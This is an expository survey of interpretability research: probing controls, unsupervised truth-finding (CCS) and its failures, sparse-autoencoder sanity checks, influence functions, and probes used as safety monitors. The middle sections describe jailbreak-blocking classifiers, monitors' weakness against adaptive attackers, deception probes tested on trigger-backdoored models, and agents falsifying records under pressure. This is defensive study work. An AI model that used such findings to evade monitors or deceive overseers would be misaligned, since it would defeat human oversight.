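In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether a model uses a property by removing that property from its activations. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

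The toy example shows why one round of removal may not be enough. Removing the cat probe's direction from the contented cat's activation, (2.6, 0.8), leaves (1.32, 1.76), which is 2.2 times the happy direction. The true strength of happy is 1, so the other 1.2 comes from cat. A second probe could use this excess to detect cats, but removing that probe's direction would also remove the happy component.

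To control for such damage, Elazar and colleagues separately removed the same number of random directions. They applied each procedure to BERT's final layer and measured how well the model still identified words.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removing property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
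| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT evidently relies on parts of speech at this point. A probe can also detect where phrases start, with accuracy well above the 59% that a constant guess would achieve, but removing that information does not hurt BERT's performance. The result for grammatical role is much weaker than it looks, because removing 738 random dimensions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations is nearly as destructive as removing grammatical role. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removing the property.

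A finding that a model does not use a property applies only to the setting tested. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did. Earlier layers might also have used the information before it was removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reproduces the overall pattern and recommends newer methods that remove a property more precisely.

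Belinkov's review, published the year after these papers, recommends measuring the probe's complexity to find out how easily a property can be read, and intervening to find out whether the network uses it. He recommends upper and lower bounds in every case, so that researchers can compare a score such as 87.8% with something. He also names a limitation that no control removes, which is that researchers must choose the property in advance and have labels for it.

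### Looking for truth without labels

That limitation matters for safety because people may want to know whether a model believes its own answer to a question they can't answer themselves. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find a direction for truth without any labels.

The method turns each question into a pair of statements. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". A linear probe assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

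- consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
- confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, but the confidence term would then be 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give a total of zero.

A probe could reach zero loss just by checking whether the text ends in "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, they chose the end that gave higher accuracy, which requires labels, but they also describe a method that doesn't.

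Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers corrected for bias towards one answer. An ordinary probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, adding absurd answers to the prompt cut its own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that adding correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop might have come from the unusual prompt and not from imitation of falsehoods. That makes the result weaker evidence that CCS can find what a model knows even when its output is wrong.

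### What else satisfies the two conditions

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that any property that flips between the two statements of a pair satisfies them. Suppose a prompt asks whether a film review is positive and mentions that a character called Alice thinks it is negative. A probe that tracks agreement with Alice would satisfy the conditions as well as one that tracks the truth.

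| Review and statement | Probe for truth | Probe for agreement with Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Good review, "It is positive" | 1 | 0 |
| Good review, "It is negative" | 0 | 1 |
| Bad review, "It is positive" | 0 | 0 |
| Bad review, "It is negative" | 1 | 1 |

Both probes give each pair two probabilities that add up to 1, one of which is zero, so both probes have a loss of zero. They disagree about the good review, and the loss does not favour the correct probe.

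The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues generalises this. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, even one assigned by coin toss, a probe has zero loss if it sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 where the property holds, and the reverse where it doesn't. Their second theorem covers probes with less extreme probabilities, using a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. Replacing each probability p in a pair with 1 − p reverses the answer but leaves this loss unchanged. Doing this for a chosen set of questions can therefore turn any probe into one that gives arbitrary answers, without changing the loss.

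The theorems show that such probes exist but don't show that training finds them. A linear probe may be unable to represent a given coin toss, and truth could still be the easiest property to find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review. The CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then predicted the reviews' sentiment no better than chance, and many identified the added word with 100% accuracy. When the researchers inserted Alice's opinion instead, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment.

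In a subtler test, example answers in the prompt showed Alice deliberately misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies but remained accurate on other topics. Simpler unsupervised methods still scored well on this test.

These experiments do not establish what the probes detected. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe that seems to track Alice's opinion may only check whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice. A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations contained readable information about the right answer, but the unsupervised search failed to find it.

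The two loss terms may have contributed little to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis on the differences between the two activations in each pair. This method does not use consistency, yet its accuracy was 70.1%, only about one point below CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) later proposed a fix for cases where another feature is more prominent than knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect the basic problem to persist, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict human writing, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

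### Did the paper need the older literature?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper complained that Burns and colleagues called their classifier a probe but did not engage with the literature on probing. He thought "contrastive probing" would have been a better name, and noted that others had already trained probes without ordinary labels. His complaint about citations is correct, as Burns and colleagues cite none of the papers on probing methods from 2016 to 2021.

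CCS adapted an existing technique rather than rediscovering it. Burns and colleagues clearly knew about linear probes, since they used one trained on labels as their upper bound, and they gave the technique a new training objective and a new purpose. Because CCS looks for what a model represents as true without using labels, it also addressed the limitation that Belinkov had described a year earlier.

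The older papers would probably not have revealed the flaw directly. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks test whether a probe memorises its labels, and CCS uses no labels. Ravichander and colleagues come closer, since they showed that activations contain many properties the task doesn't require. The nearest precedent that Farquhar and colleagues mention is a 2019 result from another field, by Francesco Locatello and others, on why unsupervised learning can't reliably separate the factors behind a dataset. Farquhar and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio, but not Hewitt and Liang or Belinkov. Still, their random "Banana" and "Shed" labels serve a similar purpose to the random tags in control tasks, because they test whether a method succeeds on a meaningless property.

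### Screening requests to deployed models

Some of the older warnings about probes don't apply to monitoring for harmful requests. A probe can be a good monitor even if it computes part of the answer itself or reads information that the model never uses. Its quality depends on how often it misses harmful requests, how often it flags harmless ones, and whether it stays accurate on inputs unlike its training data.

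Probes are attractive as safety monitors because they use activations the model has already computed, and running the probe itself takes little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

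The main difficulty was long inputs. A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 8 each and all others score −0.5. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 0.35, which is above zero, so the probe flags the prompt. In a 10,000-token prompt, the average is −0.49, so the probe misses the harmful tokens. Probes that learn which tokens to weight most heavily raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

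Training the probes on long inputs would have helped, but it cost more than ten times as much. Kramár and colleagues instead changed how the probe combines its scores across tokens. One version takes the highest score, and another averages the scores in each ten-token window and takes the highest average. Both versions worked better on long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data, and neither change helped much against attackers who adapt their prompts to the monitor.

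DeepMind's researchers also combined a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

Anthropic reached a similar design from a more expensive starting point. Its first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate language models to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate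 classifier 2% of the model's size, at almost no extra cost. (Hoagy Cunningham had also led one of the 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders.)

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the next system, which combines probes with separate classifiers. When each monitor was set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public dataset, the best linear probe blocked nearly as many attacks as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Errors also overlapped less between the probe and a classifier than between two classifiers. Less overlap helps because two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same ones. The complete system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, and Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% more computation.

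Belinkov's warning that a dataset is an imperfect stand-in for the task it represents also applies to safety probes, and DeepMind's trouble with long inputs is a serious example. Because of this problem, Kramár and colleagues made every test set differ from the training data. The Anthropic probes have a related weakness. Their training labels came from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, so the probes can learn that classifier's mistakes along with its judgements.

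### Detecting deception

Harmful requests are fairly easy to label because people can read them, but deception is harder because the label depends on what the model takes to be true. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained linear probes on generic pairs of answers to questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous. In models that Hubinger's group had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger, the probes separated misbehaviour from normal behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, these models had learned one planted behaviour, which may be easier to detect than deception that develops by itself.

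Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others published several deception probes in 2025. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that such probes can fail on role-play and pick up spurious correlations. One probe trained on role-play scored 0.94 on one test and 0.39 on another. For another probe, derived from a model's "Yes" and "No" answers when asked whether it was being deceptive, Goldowsky-Dill's group used the reverse of the expected direction because that worked in their experiments. Like Conneau and colleagues' tense probes, a lie detector can succeed on familiar data by detecting something that usually accompanies deception.

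Controls can expose some of these shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts Hewitt and Liang's method to probes that predict which activations from a model's reasoning will help it when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments outperformed this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on the other. A deception study could likewise shuffle labels within each scenario to check that a probe separates lies from honest answers rather than just detecting scenarios in which models tend to lie.

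Even a probe that detects the right property may not be accurate enough to use as a monitor. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents working under pressure. Its falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the records that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. A 2% rate would still produce 20,000 false alarms per million neutral turns. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, processing the same records. The result therefore shows that one model can represent another's falsification, which is useful for auditing but isn't evidence about what Gemini itself represented.

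Belinkov's distinction between a probe reading a property and a model using it also applies when researchers try to correct a model with a probe's direction. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes to predict when models would give false answers, then pushed the activations along the probes' directions to try to correct the answers. This failed in all seven models. In models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output predicted errors at least as well as the probes did, but the probes had the advantage of being able to raise a warning before the model wrote anything.

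## Random-network controls and simple baselines

An interpretability method can give convincing results that depend little on what the network learned. Researchers can check for this by running the method on an untrained network with random parameters to see whether the results look just as good, or by comparing the method with a much simpler one. They had used both checks on older methods years before they applied them to sparse autoencoders for large models.

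### Saliency maps that ignored the network

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. By 2018 there were many variants, and researchers often judged them by whether the maps looked sensible.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced an image classifier's learned parameters with random numbers, working back from the output through all 17 blocks. Gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

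A classical edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues explained the similarity for a network with a single random filter. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes where the image has an edge. The architecture alone can therefore produce an outline of the object.

For some methods, the result depended on how one compared the maps. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after much of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the values were soon unrelated to the original signs. Such methods roughly multiply the gradient by the image, so features of the image remain visible even when the gradient is noise.

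The test is weaker when an image contains only one object, because a correct map and an edge map may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each image contains two objects and only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks because it highlighted the relevant object and its maps differed from those of a random network. Failing the original test shows that, at least for the images tested, a method's maps needn't depend on what the network learned, but it doesn't show that the method is useless on all images.

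### Random encoders in language research

Language researchers ran the same control at the same time. In 2018 Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman trained probes for grammatical tags on several pretrained recurrent networks and on untrained ones with random parameters. The probes on untrained networks did strikingly well, but not when they had less training data. The untrained networks also preserved the identity of nearby words better than the trained ones did. With enough examples, a probe can memorise a word's usual tag from the word's identity alone, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks confirmed a year later.

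In 2019, John Wieting and Douwe Kiela proposed random encoders as a standard baseline for trained sentence encoders. They passed pretrained word vectors through untrained networks, or multiplied them by a random matrix, and trained only a classifier on the result. Well-known trained sentence encoders improved surprisingly little on these baselines, which suggests that the pretrained word vectors already contained much of the useful information.

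### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders, training k-sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised copies of each. In one copy, every parameter was random, with the same mean and variance as in the trained model. Another was randomised except for its word embeddings (the vectors the model starts with), much as in Wieting and Kiela's experiment. As a negative control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token.

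They scored the latents with an explain-and-predict test like the one O'Neill and colleagues ran on GPT-2, except that the language model judged whether marked words in a text activated the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped in the layers tested. The negative control scored close to chance.

The difference between the random networks and the negative control explains much of this. A random transformer gives the word "trainers" the same starting vector every time, and its layers scramble that vector without destroying it. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for "trainers", and a language model can easily describe it. The latent is a real feature of the activations, in that it reliably responds to a property of the input, but the network didn't learn it.

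Heap and colleagues found a sign of learning when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models it stayed lower, and most latents responded to only one or a few words. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many different words and were still easy to describe, a difference that the average score did not show.

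The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Heap and colleagues later changed the title to criticize the metrics instead, which fits the evidence better. They say explicitly that they are not claiming autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. Adam Karvonen and others, working on chess, had found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

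### Randomising the autoencoder instead

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values while the encoder learned. Another fixed the encoder's reading vectors at random values. A third let each dictionary direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

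They trained these on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the autoencoder reproduces. Sparse probing here uses only the best latent for each concept. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak.

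| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, citing baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these two results come from different baselines, and no single baseline comes close to the trained autoencoders on every measure. Across two models, three layers and two kinds of autoencoder, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each setting had only three runs, so some of the remaining comparisons could easily have missed a real difference.

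The version whose directions stay near their starting points is also only partly random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting point leaves room for a learned component of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A direction could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This version scored 0.88 for how well a language model could explain its latents, against 0.90 for the fully trained one, but its encoder was free to learn when each latent should switch on.

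The result for fully random directions is harder to dismiss. They scored within 0.03 of the trained autoencoder on probing, which uses labelled examples to pick the best of 73,728 latents. With that many latents, some will track a concept by chance. The editing test also involves some training, of a mask that selects which latents to swap. On a later layer of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test barely distinguished good dictionaries from bad ones there.

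Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When features differed widely in frequency, three of the four kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 43%. This is direct evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well and still learn the wrong dictionary. The comparisons on Gemma can't provide such evidence because nobody knows Gemma's true features.

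### The difference of means in two dimensions

Researchers also compare the autoencoder with simpler methods to see whether it is worth training. One of the simplest is the difference of means. Researchers average the model's activations for texts with a concept and subtract the average for texts without it. They can use the resulting direction to detect the concept, or add it to activations to steer the model.

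In the toy example, cat has the direction (1, 0) and happy has (0.6, 0.8). Take four sentences, with happy at strength 2 wherever it is present:

| Sentence | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Cat, happy | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 1 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Happy | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 0 |

The cat sentences average (1.6, 0.8) and the others (0.6, 0.8). Their difference is (1, 0), exactly the cat direction, because happiness is equally common in both groups and cancels out. Used as a detector, this direction makes a mistake because the happy sentence without a cat scores higher (1.2) than the plain cat sentence (1).

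Ronald Fisher solved this problem in 1936, when he looked for the combination of petal and sepal measurements that best separated species of iris. His discriminant makes the distance between the group averages as large as possible relative to the spread within the groups. The solution is

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the two averages and S is the covariance matrix within the groups. If the spread is the same in every direction, this is just the difference of means. In the toy example all the spread is along the happy direction. (S then has no inverse, but a little noise in every direction gives it one.) Fisher's direction turns away from happy and approaches (1, −0.75), which separates the four sentences perfectly.

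The direction (1, −0.75) detects cat better than (1, 0) does, but it is worse for steering. Adding (1, 0) to an activation adds one unit of cat without changing happy, while adding (1, −0.75) adds about 1.56 units of cat and removes 0.94 of happy. Stefan Haufe and others explained the same distinction to neuroscientists in 2014, warning that the weights of a good classifier of brain signals don't show what the signal looks like.

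### Sparse autoencoders against probes and prompts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It took 500 concepts from the public labels of Gemma Scope's latents, and a language model wrote texts containing each concept. The simple methods had 144 labelled examples per concept. For steering, a language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

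| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its public label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the probe steers much worse, as the toy example suggests. None of the table's four single-direction steering results is good. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that learns to detect and steer together, and it scored 0.543.

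The detection results are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they first appear. Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the failures came from badly labelled latents rather than missing features. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so many of the concepts must have been easy to spot from vocabulary. The texts with the concept also came from a different language model than those without it, which could have helped the supervised methods. Bad labels don't explain the poor steering results, though, because choosing the latent with labelled examples made the steering score slightly worse.

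In the same year Subhash Kantamneni and others compared probes on autoencoder latents with ordinary probes on 113 classification datasets. They chose conditions in which a dictionary of meaningful features ought to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but when the researchers chose the most promising method for each dataset, adding autoencoder probes to the options gave no consistent improvement. The latents also seemed useful for exposing spurious correlations and mislabelled data, but simple baselines achieved similar results.

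Two of that study's contributors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped develop sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind. In March 2025 their team published its own negative results from trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on prompts unlike the training data. Probes limited to about 20 of the autoencoder's latents fitted the training data but did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did clearly worse on those prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

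The team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but didn't abandon them. The latents had quickly revealed spurious correlations in its own dataset, and it still thought autoencoders were useful for exploring unfamiliar behaviour and finding hypotheses to test by other means. DeepMind also released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025.

### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench judged autoencoders by poor labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they checked how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags, as well as latents that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with the latents from those pairs.

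On several forums the scores roughly matched AxBench's results for LoRA and were far above the 0.14 to 0.19 that autoencoders had scored on that model. Randomly chosen latents with their public labels scored about as badly as before, so the improvement came from how the latents were selected. It also held in a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used for tuning. Removing the filter for effects on the output lowered the scores only a little, so latents that track a topic well also tend to influence it, which a correlation doesn't guarantee.

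This shows that some latents steer well. AxBench asks something harder, namely whether a method can steer towards a concept that somebody else has chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline chose the concepts it was best at, and their LoRA score comes from AxBench's different list. Simpler concepts made prompting better too, and it stayed ahead. They did not run a difference of means on the same tagged posts, which is the comparison that their title calls for. (They also write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept.)

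Jørgensen and Hansen value steering with latents mainly as a causal check on whether a latent's label is right. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend using it in products.

### Exploring before benchmarking

Some researchers doubt that benchmarks are the right test at this stage. In 2024 Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic defended qualitative research in interpretability. They argued that researchers in a young field are still working out what to measure, and that fixed metrics can stop them from noticing what is there. In their view, an observation can be good evidence without a score if it has structure that could not be an artefact of the method.

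Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford who helped create AxBench, replied in 2026 that he sympathised with this but that it can go on too long. Noam Chomsky presented Minimalism as a research programme in 1995, and linguists still joke that it has never become a theory. Potts also thinks a field without benchmarks is harder on outsiders, because popular groups get attention whatever they do, while a good score can get people to consider an unfashionable idea. He accepts that benchmarks can lead people to keep refining old ideas. But he and his colleagues made AxBench in a few months on a small budget, so a large company could replace its benchmarks as often as it liked.

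Olah and Jermyn's argument is partly convincing against AxBench, because the main attraction of autoencoders is that they may find concepts nobody thought to look for, and a test that starts from a list of concepts can't measure that. The argument is much weaker against random-network controls, which need no agreed benchmark. Researchers only have to repeat the same exploration on an untrained network, which directly tests whether a structure is an artefact.

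### Known, and mostly not repeated

The researchers who made sparse autoencoders popular knew about the random-network control. According to Heap and colleagues, Trenton Bricken's group at Anthropic ran it on one-layer transformers in 2023, and the scores clearly separated trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues saw something similar in their smallest models, but the gap narrowed in larger ones. By the time they reported this, Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The clear result in 2023 may have made repeating the control seem less urgent.

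Citations show which tradition researchers drew on. Heap and colleagues cite the saliency paper and follow its reasoning, but they cite neither of the two language studies that used random encoders. Korznikov and colleagues don't cite the saliency paper, although their title plainly echoes it.

Prompting, probes and differences of means were all familiar by 2024 and needed little compute. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration nonetheless did not compare steering with simply asking Claude to talk about the bridge. That omission is defensible if the aim was to show that the feature had a causal effect. It is harder to defend once people recommend autoencoders for steering or monitoring, because a user who can name the concept can also write a prompt or label some examples. The baselines suited those uses from the start, but researchers mostly skipped them until 2025.

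## Influence functions, from robust statistics to large language models

Influence functions estimate the effect of reweighting a training example, so researchers can use them to investigate which documents led a language model to give a particular answer. Researchers can't determine this from activations alone. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s for models with a few parameters. In 2023, a team led by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto applied it to a model with 52 billion parameters.

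### Outliers and regression

In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied how sensitive an estimate is to small changes in the data. The influence curve is essentially the estimate's first derivative, and it helps statisticians tell robust estimates from fragile ones. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4 and a median of 2.5. Changing the 10 to 1,000 raises the mean to 251.5 but leaves the median unchanged.

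Louis Jaeckel had described a similar idea, the infinitesimal jackknife, in 1972. The ordinary jackknife leaves out one observation at a time and recalculates the estimate, while Jaeckel's version only changes the observation's weight by a tiny amount. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed related diagnostics for regression, to help analysts check whether a few data points determine the fitted line. One of their datasets had 24 observations and 10 variables, so computing exact answers was feasible. Cook (1986) doubted that the influence curve was the right foundation for such diagnostics and thought it might hinder more than help.

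### The formula and its error

Suppose training finds the parameters θ that minimise the average loss R(θ) over n examples. If example z gets a small extra weight ε, training instead minimises

R(θ) + εL(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. At a minimum the slope is zero. The extra term adds a slope of ε∇L(z), and the parameters must shift by some amount Δ to cancel it. How far they shift depends on the curvature of the loss. The matrix of second derivatives of R, called the Hessian and written H, describes this curvature. To first order in Δ,

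ε∇L(z) + (H + ε∇²L(z))Δ = 0

When ε is tiny, so is Δ, and the term that multiplies them together is negligible. Dropping it gives

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

Upweighting an example by a small ε therefore changes the model's parameters by approximately −ε times the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient. Removing the example means setting ε to −1/n.

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which is the θ that minimises the average of ½(z − θ)². At θ = 4, the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the influence of the 10 is 6. Dropping the 10 changes its weight by ε = −1/4, so the estimated fall in the mean is 6/4 = 1.5. The actual fall is 2, from 4 to 2.

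The whole gap comes from the term that the formula drops. The 10 contributed a quarter of the curvature, so removing it leaves 3/4, and dividing 1.5 by 3/4 gives exactly 2. For a mean of n numbers, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so with 1,000 numbers the estimate is only 0.1% too small.

To get the effect on the loss for a test example, one multiplies by that example's gradient:

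−∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A negative value means that more weight on z would improve the prediction. Without H⁻¹, the formula would only compare the two gradients. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which changing the parameters barely raises the loss on the other training examples.

### Bringing it to neural networks

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) avoids writing out the matrix. It uses two procedures to calculate H⁻¹v, the product of the inverse Hessian and a vector v, and both need only products of the Hessian itself with vectors. A technique from 1994 computes each of these products with about as much computation as a gradient.

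The first, conjugate gradients, turns the inversion into an optimisation problem, because H⁻¹v is the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt. Each step goes through all the training data, which is slow for large datasets.

The second is a stochastic approximation, later known as LiSSA, that Naman Agarwal and others had published in 2016. It starts with r = v and repeats

r ← v + (I − H)r

where I is the identity matrix, and the Hessian of one randomly chosen example stands in for H at each step. With a single parameter, H = 0.5 and v = 1, exact steps give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the right answer of 2. After one such calculation for a test example, scoring each training example takes only a gradient and a multiplication.

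Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the results of retraining. The estimates closely matched the results for logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples.

They also showed several uses:

- **Finding the cause of errors.** A model predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children from its training data, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children. Its coefficients didn't reveal why, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones than the feature for being a child. For one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other example.
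- **Attacking a model through its data.** By changing one of 1,800 training images too slightly for a person to see, they could flip the prediction for 57% of 591 test images of dogs and fish. Changing ten flipped all but one.
- **Finding wrong labels.** They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or not. Checking the emails with the greatest influence on their own predictions found the errors faster than checking those with the highest loss.

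In all three cases, the trained part of the model was a logistic regression or equivalent to one. The formula's assumptions hold for such models, so these successes are little evidence that it works for networks trained end to end.

### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian is invertible, but deep networks usually violate all three assumptions.

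If a model predicts a number as a + b and the best prediction is 4, then (1, 3) and (2, 2) are equally good parameters. The loss is flat along the line through them, so the Hessian has no inverse, and retraining from a different starting point may end somewhere else on the line. Developers also tend to stop training before the model reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting, and there the loss can curve downwards in some directions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible but changes the answer. In the example of the mean, a damping of 0.5 reduces the estimated fall from 1.5 to 1.

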